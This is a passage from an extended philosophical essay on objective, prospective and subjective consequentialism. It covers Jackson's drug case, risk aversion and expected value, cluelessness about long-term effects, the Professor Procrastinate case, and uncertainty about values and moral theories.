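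A non-consequentialist might reply that how wrong an act is need not depend only on how much harm it does. Breaking a promise, for example, could be more wrong than failing to help someone even when it does less harm. This reply may help Graham, whose defence of objectivism is not limited to consequentialism, but it doesn't help an objective consequentialist, who holds that an act's wrongness depends on how good its outcome is.

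Graham also argues for objectivism from advice, using a case like that of the friend who has seen the die. Someone has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. His friend knows that it is now 6 p.m., but all his own evidence indicates that it isn't. Graham thinks that if the friend tells him he is obliged to turn on the light, what the friend says is true.

Mason replies that this begs the question, and that the friend is only saying what their own evidence supports. Suppose a knowledgeable colleague tells Jill, "You should prescribe B!" Even though her own evidence favours A, Jill wouldn't call this false. She wouldn't simply obey either, but would ask what the colleague knew. An objectivist can explain her question just as well, as an attempt to find out which drug she objectively ought to prescribe.

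### Several senses of "ought"

Derek Parfit, who discussed a version of Jackson's case in 2011, concluded that "right" and "wrong" have many senses, all of them useful. Sepielli calls philosophers who distinguish objective from subjective reasons "Dividers", and those who argue about which kind of reason is the real one "Debaters". The classification can vary with the concept, since someone may think there are two kinds of "ought" but only one kind of obligation.

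Sepielli illustrates the disagreement with the 2000 American football draft, in which professional teams took turns choosing new players. The San Francisco 49ers chose the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi ahead of Tom Brady. Carmazzi never played in a regular-season game for them, while Brady became one of the greatest quarterbacks in history. Should the 49ers have chosen Brady? Debaters think the question has a single answer, which may depend on how the players turned out or on what the team could have known. Dividers say that in one sense the team should have chosen Brady and in another it was right to choose Carmazzi.

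A Divider can similarly say that Jill objectively ought to prescribe the cure and subjectively ought to prescribe A. If "ought" is subjective in premise 2 and "right" is objective in premise 3, premise 3 is false. If both are subjective, the argument shows only that the subjectively right option need not be the best, which an objectivist can accept.

Debaters object that this leaves Jill with conflicting instructions. She is certain that she objectively ought not to prescribe A but subjectively ought to. They infer that she needs a further, practical "ought" to decide which instruction to follow.

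Sepielli denies that Jill would feel any conflict. When people are certain of the relevant facts, they can use the objective "ought". Someone who knows that stopping for coffee will make him late for a meeting asks what he should do, given that fact. If he isn't sure whether it will make him late, he asks what to do given the chance that it will. Similarly, when Jill concludes that she subjectively ought to prescribe A, she has already taken into account that it isn't the best drug for John, so that fact can't count against her conclusion as if it were new.

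He supports this with an analogy from the philosopher John Broome between possible states of the world and people. Suppose Jill has to choose one policy for two patients. Policy A gives each of them 90. Policy B gives the first 100 and the second −100, and policy C does the reverse. Policy A is the fair choice even though neither patient does best under it, and nobody would think this left a further dispute to settle. Likewise, drug A takes proper account of both possible states of the world, although it isn't the best drug in either.

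This is a good answer to the claim that Jill still doesn't know what to do. But it also means the subjective "ought" settles her choice, while the objective facts about John's health supply the values that go into it. Dividers who accept this answer agree with prospectivists about how Jill should choose, even if they also recognise an objective sense of "right". They still have to explain how the two senses are connected, which is the subject of Dorsey's *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*.

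Sepielli himself defines what someone subjectively ought to do as her best attempt at doing what she has objective reason to do. He compares this to an investor asking which strategy would be her best attempt at making money. She doesn't need a concept of "subjective money" to ask that. Prescribing A is not an attempt to give John the complete cure, so this definition works only if Jill's objective reasons concern John's health as a whole and not just the best available outcome.

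Dividers sometimes say that any remaining dispute about "right" is like arguing over whether a vodka martini is really a martini, since we could use the word more broadly without losing anything. Debaters can reply that rightness matters for more than the agent's own choice. Sepielli notes that people who think they acted wrongly may apologise or offer compensation, and people who think someone else is acting wrongly may intervene.

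These practices don't clearly support either side. The man who takes a jacket identical to his own from a cloakroom should return it and apologise, even though he couldn't have known it wasn't his. Jill doesn't seem to owe John an apology for prescribing A, even if they later learn that B would have cured him. An objectivist says both the man and Jill acted wrongly, and so needs some other explanation of the difference. A prospectivist says neither did, and can explain that the man should return the jacket because it belongs to someone else.

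### Goodness and bestness

Mason agrees that Jill ought to prescribe A but thinks the example alone is no argument for prospectivism. Feldman considered a similar case and kept his view, so appealing to intuition won't persuade an objectivist willing to do the same.

Jackson himself argued that an ethical theory has to guide action. The fact that an act would have the best results can't guide Jill unless it is in some way present to her mind, so he thought ethics needed "a story from the inside of an agent". Mason replies that prospectivism can also fail to guide action, because the evidence may support a conclusion that a particular agent can't work out.

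Mason adapts a case that Smith devised to show this. Suppose Jill has three treatments, E, F and G. She knows that the patient will probably lose a foot if she chooses E, and that one of F and G will cure him while the other will kill him. This time her evidence indicates which is the cure, and a more reasonable doctor would see it, but Jill can't. She therefore knows that E is not the prospectively best treatment. It still seems she shouldn't risk F or G. If the original case refutes objectivism because Jill ought to choose an option she knows isn't best, this one should refute evidence-based prospectivism for the same reason.

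Using Jill's actual beliefs would avoid the problem, because E would have the best prospects given those beliefs. But her beliefs might be crazy. Mason reports that Zimmerman also objects that if obligation depended entirely on what people thought was best, they could always discover their obligations by introspection, and even Hitler might have acted rightly. Mason adds that a purely subjective theory gives little guidance. If someone asks for advice because she doesn't know whether keeping a promise matters more than doing good, she learns nothing from being told to do what she thinks is right.

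Mason's own argument for prospectivism depends on why outcomes matter to a consequentialist. She imagines a tennis player with three strategies. Strategy A will win her a lot of points but not the match. One of strategies B and C will win her the match easily and the other will lose it badly, but she doesn't know which. If only winning matters, she should choose B or C. We can represent this by giving a win a value of 1 and every other result a value of 0, so that A has an expected value of 0 and B and C each have an expected value of 1/2.

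Jill's choice has the same structure, but its second-best outcome is worth a great deal. John would be much better off partly cured than dead, and a consequentialist cares how well off he is. Mason calls the view that only the best outcome counts "bestness fetishism", and thinks people confuse it with consequentialism. If what matters is the amount of goodness, it is irrational to risk a very bad outcome for a slight improvement. Mason likewise concludes that the company's investment program should pick the prospectively best option. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies had earlier argued, similarly, that "a miss is not always as bad as a mile".

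Mason contrasts this with absolutist deontology, on which certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Suppose an agent must press one of three buttons. Button A will kill one person. Either B or C will kill 1,000 people and the other will kill nobody, but she can't tell which is which. An absolutist whose principle is "Kill no one" can offer her no further guidance, since pressing A breaks the principle. A consequentialist can say that one death is much less bad than an even chance of 1,000, so she should press A. Mason argues that because consequentialism ranks outcomes by how good they are, it can and should take uncertainty into account when defining the right act.

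An objective consequentialist can accept much of this and keep the criterion of actual value. If B is the cure, the actual values of A, B and C are 90, 100 and −100. The objectivist can say that B is right, A is nearly as good and C is a disaster. This ranking gives weight to every amount of goodness, so it is not bestness fetishism. If the objectivist adds a rule for choosing under uncertainty, the ranking also explains why Jill should prescribe A when she doesn't know which drug is the cure.

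Mason therefore needs a reason to put that rule into the criterion of rightness. She argues that rightness is an instruction to an agent, and should be adapted to the agent's situation as far as the instruction's aim allows. This is consistent with her criticism of Jackson, because she doesn't require every agent to be able to follow the instruction. But an objectivist who follows Bales will deny that a criterion of rightness has to be an instruction. Mason replies that the objectivist can call the option "best" instead of "right".

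The argument also requires that amounts of goodness can be weighed against one another. Mason allows that there may be discontinuities in moral value, but sets them aside for simplicity. For example, if a death were worse than any number of untreated skin complaints, no finite numbers could represent both on a single scale. She accepts that a theory may then be unable to include uncertainty in its account of rightness.

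## Why the expectation, and what if the agent cannot work it out?

Jackson's doctor should prescribe the safe drug, but several rules for handling risk would lead her to do so. To tell the rules apart, we need a choice in which the safer option has the lower expected value. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines an official in a city where 1,000 people have caught a deadly disease. She can choose a risky response, which is equally likely to save all of them or none, or a safe one, which will certainly save 400. The risky response saves 500 people in expectation, yet many of us would choose the safe one.

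Zhao also describes a game-show contestant playing for charity. She has won $50,000 and can either keep it or stake it on a $1 million question, which she has a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly. Staking the money has an expected value of $100,000. Zhao stipulates that every dollar does the charity as much good as the last, so the contestant can't defend walking away by saying that the first $50,000 matters most. Subjective consequentialists have to say that walking away is wrong. They need an argument for this, because caution seems at least permissible.

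### The long run

One argument is that maximising expected value does best over many choices. Suppose a coin toss pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. One toss has an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation (spread) of $150. Over n independent tosses, the expected gain grows to $50n, while the standard deviation grows only to $150√n. For 100 tosses the figures are $5,000 and $1,500, and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand, so someone who turns down a single toss may well accept a hundred.

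The tosses have to be independent. If one toss settled all 100 bets, she would either win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and anyone who refused the single bet would refuse this one too. Real risks are often linked this way. An official who relies on the same mistaken model of disease in every epidemic will tend to fail every time.

Even with independent risks, the argument falls short. If officials used the risky response in 100 separate epidemics, there would still be about a 2.8 per cent chance that they saved no more people than the safe response would have. That chance is small, but a risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than their size and probability would suggest. As Zhao points out, telling her that they are improbable may beg the question. An official who will face only one such epidemic can also ask why the results of a hundred should determine what she does.

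### What the representation theorems prove

Decision theorists usually defend maximising the expectation with a representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version starts from conditions on which options are permissible, and these conditions look plausible whatever one thinks about risk. For example, a permissible option should remain permissible when some of the other options become unavailable. The most important condition for this debate is the sure-thing principle, which concerns events the agent can't influence. If she ought to choose an option supposing such an event occurs, and ought to choose it supposing the event doesn't occur, then she ought to choose it.

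If the permissible options satisfy the full set of conditions, they are exactly the options with the highest expected utility under some utility function, which is more or less unique. The theorem shows that better outcomes have higher utility, but not that an outcome's utility is its value.

The official can therefore satisfy every condition and still choose the safe response. Suppose her utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. The safe response has a utility of √400 = 20, and the risky one has an expected utility of 1/2 × √1,000, or about 15.8. Choosing the safe response maximises her expected utility but not expected value. Zhao quotes the philosopher James Dreier, who thinks it misleading to present "maximise expected utility" as advice, because anyone who satisfies the conditions is already doing so and anyone who violates them has no utility function whose expectation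 they could maximise.

*Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer, 2019) raises a different objection, that even if rational choices always maximise some quantity, this doesn't explain why maximising it makes them rational. A consequentialist also has to connect the quantity with the value they think ultimately matters.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a stronger conclusion by adding moral premises to expected utility theory. He assumed impartiality and the ex ante Pareto principle, which says roughly that we ought to choose one option over another if it is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account. From all three assumptions he derived a form of utilitarianism for populations of a fixed size.

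Suppose each infected person in the disease case is equally likely to be among the 400 whom the safe response would save. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if the official plays safe and a 50 per cent chance if she gambles. The gamble is better for every one of them, so the Pareto principle requires it, however the official feels about risk. This seems to me the best argument for gambling. But if the official knows which 400 people would live, the safe response is better for those people, and the principle no longer requires the gamble. She could also reject the principle because she thinks a chance of losing everyone is bad in a way that individuals' prospects don't reflect.

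### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The square-root function makes the thousandth life count for less than the first, which is odd for a theory about saving lives. On other risk-averse views, every life counts equally and the worse outcomes get extra weight. Zhao mentions Lara Buchak's risk-adjusted expected-utility theory as a rival to the orthodox theory.

A simple rule of this kind starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Under this rule, the risky response scores 0 + (1/2)² × 1,000 = 250 and the safe response scores 400, so the official should choose the safe response.

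Such rules typically violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose, for example, that the disease is equally likely to be mild or severe. If it is severe, the two responses have the same results as before. If it is mild, the risky response saves 995 people and the safe one saves all 1,000.

| | Severe (1/2) | Mild (1/2) | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky response** | 1,000 or 0, equally likely | 995 | 560 |
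| **Safe response** | 400 | 1,000 | 550 |

The risky response now has a 3/4 chance of saving at least 995 people and a 1/4 chance of saving the other five, so its score is (3/4)² × 995 + (1/4)² × 5 = 560. The safe response scores 400 + (1/2)² × 600 = 550, so the rule recommends the risky response. But if the official first found out whether the disease was mild or severe, the rule would recommend the safe response either way.

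That looks like a serious defect. A defender can reply that risk belongs to an option's whole spread of outcomes, and that we lose sight of it when we look at one half of the table at a time. On this view the sure-thing principle assumes away the very thing that risk-averse people care about. The theorem can't settle this, because the principle is one of its premises. (For an artificial agent, someone would also have to decide whose attitude to risk it should have.)

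### Estimating or pursuing actual value

A more direct argument is that the agent should maximise expected value because it is her best estimate of actual value, which is what she really cares about. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies developed a related view in 1992, which Feldman (2006) sets out and criticises in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*.

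Oddie and Menzies hold that an agent ought ideally to maximise value weighted by objective chances, as in Hájek's later proposal. Since she seldom knows the chances, she should average over her hypotheses about them. For example, if she thinks a treatment's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, she should use 0.4. They call the value calculated this way the option's K-value, and say she should choose the option that maximises it.

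Someone who treats expected value as an estimate of the actual outcome has to say what makes an estimate good. If the contestant stakes her winnings, she will end with either $1 million or nothing. The mean of her possible results is $100,000, but the median is nothing, since she will probably lose. The mean minimises the expected square of the error, while the median minimises its expected size. A contestant who compared medians would keep her $50,000. So we need a reason to average in that way before we can call the mean the best estimate.

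Mason denies that choosing the prospectively best option is a way of approximating the actually best one. Jill knows that drug A won't turn out best, so she can hardly be choosing it to get the best result. More information would help her because it could lead to a better outcome, and this explanation doesn't require expected value to be an estimate of anything.

Spencer judges a rule by how well it serves an agent's pursuit of actual value, and scores it by the actual value she expects to get by following it. In his example, an agent must choose one of three boxes. The middle box contains $9. One outer box contains $10 and the other is empty, but she can't tell which is which. "Take the fullest box" would score 10, but she can't follow it. Choosing a box most likely to be the fullest scores 5, because she would pick one of the outer two. Maximising expected value leads her to the middle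 box and scores 9.

Spencer shows that this generalises to all rules whose recommendations depend only on the agent's own probabilities and values. Each rule's score in a given choice is the expected value of the option it picks, or the average of the expected values if it allows several options. No such rule can therefore beat one that always picks an option with the highest expected value.

Unlike the representation theorems, this explains why a consequentialist would care about expected value. But Spencer's score is itself an expectation. A risk-averse agent could instead score each rule by a risk-weighted average of its results, and by the same reasoning her own rule would come out best. Spencer acknowledges that there are many other ways to score rules, and defends his on the grounds that it is simple and that no rule ever scores higher on it than maximising actual value.

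Spencer also thinks that expected value is sometimes too unstable to guide anyone. Suppose an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put $50 in each box if it expected her to take the envelope, and otherwise all $100 in the box it expected her not to take. Whatever her probabilities, the expected values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's $40. But as soon as she settles on a box, she has strong evidence that it is empty. Spencer thinks she should take the envelope. He concludes that expected value is the right quantity in nearly all choices, but that another must replace it in cases like this.

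### Ignoring risk as a policy

Zhao repairs the long-run argument to try to persuade risk-averse people on their own terms. Even if the official never faces the same epidemic again, she and other people will face many other choices between a risky option and a safer one with lower expected value. If there are enough of these choices, their risks are independent, and no single choice dominates the rest, almost everyone would prefer to take the option with the higher expected value every time.

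The exceptions are the few people with extraordinary risk aversion, whose utility falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get worse. Zhao describes someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

Preferring a long series of gambles doesn't yet give the official a reason to gamble today. Zhao answers that she should choose the best plan for her life and carry it out, which decision theorists call resolute choice. The alternative, sophisticated choice, is to predict her later choices and choose the best act given those. If she does that, she may reason that she will play safe in her last decision, because no long run will be left. She will then play safe in the decision before it, and so on back to the present. She ends up always playing safe, though she would have preferred a lifetime of gambles and could have had it.

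Zhao makes a similar argument about groups. If every official plays safe, they get a result that none of them prefers, so each should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. An official may object that her own choice won't affect what the others do. Zhao replies that the official would be making an exception of herself without justification.

Zhao accepts that the conclusion has exceptions. Someone near the end of her life may have too few choices left, and one enormous decision may outweigh all the others. The argument also conflicts with subjective consequentialism, which assesses each act by its own expected value, whereas Zhao assesses an act by the plan or rule it belongs to. A risk-averse person who thinks each act should be judged on its own can agree that the policy of gambling is better and still choose the safe option today.

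### When nobody can do the sum

The official knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but real agents rarely do. Many utilitarians turned to expected value because nobody can tell which act will turn out best. Feldman argues that this doesn't help, since expected value is even harder to work out. To identify the best act, an agent needs to know her alternatives, all their consequences until the end of time, and how good those consequences are. To identify the act with the highest expected value, she needs to know every outcome each alternative might have, along with its value and its probability on her evidence, and then calculate the expected value of each alternative.

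Feldman imagines Jill attempting this. He found at least 24,000 drugs that doctors could prescribe in the United States, and doses and combinations give her millions of alternatives. Each has thousands of possible outcomes or more, because an outcome is a complete way the world might go. In one of them, the patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has no idea what value or probability to assign to this outcome, and asking only for her own opinion doesn't help, because she has never formed one. Feldman has the same complaint about K-value. An ordinary person may have the materials for the calculation, but that doesn't mean she can do it, just as having a chisel and a block of stone wouldn't enable her to carve Michelangelo's *David*.

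The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested in reply that people may be able to see which option has the highest expected value without calculating it. Feldman doubts that anyone can do this. Smart had already accepted that utilitarians often have to rely on imprecise methods. But Feldman asks why, if imprecise methods are good enough, an objectivist can't use them to guess which act has the highest actual value.

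An objectivist can guess too, but the guesses will lead to different choices. Jill will choose drug B or C if she guesses which drug is best, but A if she roughly estimates the odds and the stakes. Expected value can therefore improve her decision even when she can't calculate it. Feldman's argument does defeat one defence of expected value, which is that it is the right criterion because ordinary people can apply it.

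The difficulty of calculating expected value is also a problem for the view that people are blameless exactly when they maximise it. Feldman describes a doctor who has been drinking too much and keeps making mistakes in his calculations. He gives up and hands over the first bottle in his drawer, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected value. A second doctor checks his figures twice, but a burst of solar radiation has affected his calculator, and he prescribes a treatment with a lower expected value. The view implies that we should excuse the drunk doctor and blame the careful one. Feldman thinks someone who wants to avoid blame should sometimes calculate, and at other times consult an expert or toss a coin.

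### Harry and the demand for guidance

An agent may have only a few options and still not know the probabilities. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, uses such a case against Zimmerman. As Mason retells it, a doctor named Harry has three treatments, each of which might cure his patient. He doesn't know any of the probabilities, but he knows the worst that each treatment could do. The patient could lose the use of a foot with treatment E, the left hand with F, or the right hand with G, and each of these harms is worse than the one before. A colleague who knows more tells Harry that E is not the prospectively best treatment.

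Harry doesn't know whether F or G is best. If he gives up E, he risks the patient's hand on a guess, so it seems he should still choose E. He then knowingly departs from prospectivism, as Jill did from objectivism.

Mason replies that E is still the prospectively best option if that depends on Harry's actual beliefs, because the colleague has told him only what is best given the colleague's own information. Mason's own version, in which Jill can't work out what her evidence supports, is a successful counterexample to the standard of a reasonable person's beliefs. Smith doesn't think such cases refute either view, because she accepts both an objective and a subjective "ought". Zimmerman did change his position, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* describes his revision as significant.

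A prospectivist could give Harry another rule, such as averaging over the probabilities that his colleague might have in mind. But Harry may not know how plausible each set of probabilities is, and would then need a further rule for handling that uncertainty. If a criterion of rightness has to be usable by every agent, the need for further rules can continue indefinitely, since there may always be someone who can't apply the latest one. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, calls it an unfortunate upshot that there may be no very helpful answer to the question of what to do when one doesn't know what one ought to do.

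Mason points out that guidance is a matter of degree. Almost anyone can follow an instruction to walk to the door and turn the handle, but only a very wise person could follow an instruction to balance magnanimity and justice. If we require only that a moderately competent person could use the criterion, the regress needn't start, but some agents will be left without help. An objectivist can then ask why leaving many agents without help should refute objectivism if leaving a few doesn't refute prospectivism.

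The regress is therefore a problem for people who reject actual value on the ground that it can't guide action, but it doesn't affect Mason's own argument from amounts of goodness. Harry, at least, can decide without a regress by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is E. This rule uses no probabilities, so it isn't a rule of maximising expected value.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

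Consequentialists count all the consequences of an act, and most of them lie far in the future. In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell (2023) reconstructs an argument that James Lenman made in 2000. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be, but according to consequentialism those effects determine what we ought to do. So if consequentialism is true, we have no idea what we ought to do. Lenman thinks an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action, so he concludes that consequentialism is inadequate.

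A doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago might have saved an ancestor of Hitler. Small acts can matter as much, through the tiny differences in timing that Hájek mentions. Someone who drives to work delays other drivers by a few seconds, which may eventually change who is born. The long-term effects of driving may therefore be far larger than anything the driver can foresee.

Subjective consequentialists can reply that such effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose that saving a stranger might cause a distant disaster costing D lives, with probability p, and might prevent an equally large one, with probability q. Then:

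Expected lives gained by saving the stranger = 1 + (q − p) × D

If the agent has no more reason to expect one disaster than the other, p and q are equal, and the second term is zero however large D is. So she ought to save the stranger. An objective consequentialist can't give this reply, because on that view whether the act is right depends on which disaster would actually follow.

The reply assumes that when we have no evidence either way, we should treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Lenman objects that principles of this kind are unreliable. For example, someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes the probability of red one half, or into red, blue and green, which makes it one third. Hilary Greaves accepts that a general principle has problems, but in 2016 she defended a restricted one for cases where the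 evidence is symmetrical. For instance, picking up a pen with the left hand might cause typhoons centuries from now, but we have the same reasons to think that picking it up with the right hand might.

Other cases have no such symmetry. Preventing child deaths from malaria may lead to a permanently larger population, and there are reasons to think this would be good and reasons to think it would be bad. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The reasons on each side are different and we don't know how to weigh them, so we can't assume that p and q are equal. If D is a million lives, saving the stranger has negative expected value if p exceeds q by more than one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probabilities that precisely.

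There may not even be precise probabilities to estimate. Some philosophers represent the agent's uncertainty by a set of probability functions, each of which gives the act a different expected value. Greaves tentatively holds that when different acts are best on different functions, it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do. A more permissive view allows any act that has the highest expected value on at least one function. Andreas Mogensen worries that almost everything would then be permissible. Theories of ambiguity aversion, which concern choice with unknown probabilities, can give definite verdicts, but they use rules other than maximising expected value.

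Chappell thinks we should go on saving lives. If we can't tell whether the long-term effects count for or against an act, they give us no reason either way, and the one life we know we can save still counts. Those who disagree have to show that some other estimate is better. He also rejects Lenman's claim that a moral theory must always guide action. If the fate of the world depended on whether someone pulled a lever left or right, and she had no idea which would save it, we wouldn't conclude that its fate didn't matter.

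I find the lever example convincing, but the argument about saving lives works less well for malaria. We have evidence about the effects of a larger population, and setting those effects aside treats their expected value as zero, which is the estimate in dispute. Chappell could still say that a donor with a few hundred dollars should ignore these effects because she is unlikely to work them out, while a foundation with billions should investigate. That is sensible advice about how to spend time, but it doesn't establish that saving the child has the higher expected value.

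The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simple rules of thumb don't obviously escape the problem. We can learn from experience which rules have good results over a few years, but not over thousands. We may also be unable to conceive of the consequences that matter most, just as Neolithic people could not have conceived of their effects on the twenty-first century.

### Agents who will not follow through

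Some agents know exactly what each course of action would lead to and lack only the self-control to take the best one. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described such a case in 1986, and *Objective Consequentialism and Avoidable Imperfections* (van Someren Greve, 2012) uses it to compare two forms of objective consequentialism. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting it off and never write the review, although he could. That would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it.

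According to actualism, an agent ought to choose the act that would have the best outcome if he performed it. If Procrastinate accepts, he will not write the review, so he ought to decline. According to possibilism, an agent ought to choose the act that allows the best outcome he could bring about. Procrastinate could accept and then write the review, so he ought to accept.

Van Someren Greve argues against actualism from the connection between obligations and reasons. If someone ought to do something, they have most reason to do it. For a consequentialist, the weight of a reason depends on the value of what the agent can bring about. Procrastinate can bring about the best outcome, a finished review, but not by declining. So he doesn't have most reason to decline, and it is false that he ought to.

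An actualist can reply that Procrastinate can't write the review today. All he can do today is accept or decline, and accepting will lead to the worst outcome. This is useful advice for someone who knows his own weaknesses. It also excuses him too easily, because his avoidable failure to write becomes the reason he needn't accept.

The same disagreement arises for expected value. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If Procrastinate thinks that he will write the review with probability r, and treats this like any other uncertainty, accepting has an expected value of 10r, so he should accept only if r is greater than 0.6. A possibilist will object that he is forecasting his own choice as if it were outside his control, when he could decide to write.

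Zhao takes a middle position between possibilism and actualism. Zhao thinks a philosopher who knows he won't be able to stop himself making a scathing remark at an old acquaintance's talk should stay away, but that people should keep to a plan when nothing prevents them from doing so. Zhao's defence of ignoring risk relies on this second claim, because it requires people to go on gambling near the end of the series, when they would rather play safe. If we can foresee that the official will lose her nerve, a possibilist can still recommend the plan, but an actualist has to ask whether gambling today is worthwhile given the safe choices she will make later.

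## What if the agent is wrong about what is valuable?

People make mistakes about what matters, but in nearly all the cases philosophers use to argue for expected value, the agent has correct values and is ignorant of something else. Professor Procrastinate, for example, knows what a finished book review is worth, and Jill knows that death is worse than a rash.

### Whose beliefs, probabilities and values?

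Mason separates three inputs to judging whether an act is prospectively best: the agent's beliefs about her situation, the probabilities she assigns, and the values of the outcomes. In Jill's case, these are her belief that she has three drugs to choose from, her even odds that drug B is the cure, and her ranking of a cure above a partial cure and death. For each input, a theorist can use the agent's own, the one a reasonable person in her position would have, or the correct one, if there is one.

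An agent with correct beliefs about everything would know how each act would turn out, so using correct beliefs leads back to objective consequentialism. Using correct values doesn't, because someone can know exactly what matters and still not know which drug is the cure.

Suppose that Ellis, a farmer, is sending pigs to market on a day that may be hot. A sealed lorry is cheaper than a ventilated one, and the saving is worth 10 to his family. On a hot day the pigs in a sealed lorry would suffer badly, which, let us suppose, is as bad as a loss of 200. The forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of heat, and Ellis believes it, but he gives no weight to animal suffering. If w is the weight given to the pigs' suffering, from 0 for none to 1 for the correct amount, then:

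Expected gain from the sealed lorry = 10 − w × 0.2 × 200 = 10 − 40w

| Values used | Weight (w) | Expected gain | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ellis's own** | 0 | 10 | sealed |
| **Reasonable in his society** | 0.1 | 6 | sealed |
| **Correct** | 1 | −30 | ventilated |

An objective consequentialist also uses the correct values, but judges the choice by the actual weather. Choosing the sealed lorry was right if the day was cool, because it gained 10, and wrong if the day was hot, because it made a net loss of 190.

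On the fully subjective version, Ellis does what he ought to do. Mason notes that people sometimes say an officer brainwashed by years in the army "did the right thing" in ordering a court martial, because he sincerely thought it was his duty. But they are judging his conscience. If Ellis began to wonder whether pigs matter, this version would give him no guidance beyond his own opinion.

Mason prefers a reasonable understanding of value, and accepts that what is reasonable might vary over time and between cultures. The figure of 0.1 in the table illustrates a drawback of this view. If almost everyone around Ellis ignores animals, a reasonable person there may give pigs so little weight that the sealed lorry counts as the right choice, as it does for any weight below a quarter.

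A defender could argue that ignoring pigs is never reasonable, whatever the neighbours think. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) tentatively proposes that someone who receives false moral testimony always has evidence against it, so the testimony cannot justify a false belief. If so, Ellis's neighbours could not make his view reasonable by assuring him that it is right. Reasonable values would then be closer to correct ones, so Mason's standard would differ less from one that uses correct values throughout.

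### Jackson's mixed standard

On Mason's reading, Jackson combines the agent's actual beliefs with reasonable probabilities and correct values. Jackson treats consequentialism's ranking of outcomes as a ranking of what we ought to desire, so Ellis's indifference to pigs doesn't enter the calculation. Mason isn't certain about the probabilities, because Jackson's phrase "subjective probability function" could mean the probabilities the agent actually assigns.

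On that second reading, factual mistakes can change what an agent ought to do, but moral mistakes can't. If Ellis cared about pigs as he should but sincerely put the chance of heat at 1 per cent, the sealed lorry would have an expected gain of 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8, and he ought to use it.

Using the correct values avoids approving of whatever people sincerely value. But Jackson rejected objectivism because a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind, and the correct value of a pig's suffering is no more present to Ellis's mind than the identity of the cure is to Jill's. Jackson could answer that a moral theory has to add something to what people already value, which it couldn't do if it took its values from each agent. That is a good reason to use the correct values, but it means the agent may not know some of what determines the right act.

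*Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) turns this into an objection about luck. Thomas Nagel pointed out that we think people should be judged only for what they control, yet we praise and blame them for much that they don't. Jackson's standard doesn't judge a careful doctor by an unlucky outcome, but Heydari Fard argues that luck still affects the judgement through the agent's desires. She cites studies in which people showed less desire to help a victim when others nearby weren't helping, without being aware of the influence. Whether a passer-by has the desires he ought to have may therefore depend on the people around him.

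She argues that Jackson faces a dilemma. If his theory doesn't explain how to acquire the right desires, people are at fault under it for influences they couldn't detect. If it does explain this, following its advice may make their desires worse in other situations. For example, Jalisa, a nurse, has learned not to be distressed by pain, which makes her better at her job, but at home she no longer responds to her partner's pain as she should.

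The nurse's case is less damaging than it looks. Her training may have the highest expected value even after counting the harm to her partner. Railton similarly thought Juan might have reason to keep a character that sometimes led him to act wrongly. A consequentialist can recommend the training and still say she ought to comfort her partner.

How strong the rest of the argument is depends on how we read Jackson. Heydari Fard takes him to hold that an act is right if it either has the best outcome or comes from the right motives. On that reading, Jill would act rightly if she gambled on drug B and it happened to be the cure, which is hard to reconcile with the point of the example. On Mason's reading, an act is right if it has the highest expected value by the correct values, whatever the agent's motives. The passer-by then ought to help whoever else is in the street, and luck affects only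 whether he does so, not what he ought to do.

Luck still affects blame. Heydari Fard says Jackson assumes that wrong acts and blameworthy acts are the same. If they are, the passer-by deserves blame for an influence he couldn't have noticed. Jackson could drop the assumption and say that the passer-by acted wrongly but isn't to blame. But Moore defended objectivism by making the same distinction, so Jackson could no longer dismiss that defence when Moore applied it to doctors.

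### Weighing moral theories by their probability

So far Ellis has been certain that pigs don't matter. Suppose instead that he has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.4 that their suffering counts fully and 0.6 that it doesn't count at all. A natural suggestion is that he should treat this like his uncertainty about the weather, and William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended a version of it in 2020. Catholic theologians debated a similar question in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. Ted Lockhart revived the subject with a book in 2000.

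The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Write P(T) for the probability of theory T, and C(a, T) for the choiceworthiness of act a if T is true, after allowing for uncertainty about the facts. Then:

Expected choiceworthiness of a = Σ P(T) × C(a, T)

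Ellis thinks there is a 0.6 probability that pigs don't matter. Choosing the sealed lorry over the ventilated one gains 10 if he is right and loses 30 if pigs do matter, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6. He ought to pay for ventilation, even though he thinks pigs probably don't matter.

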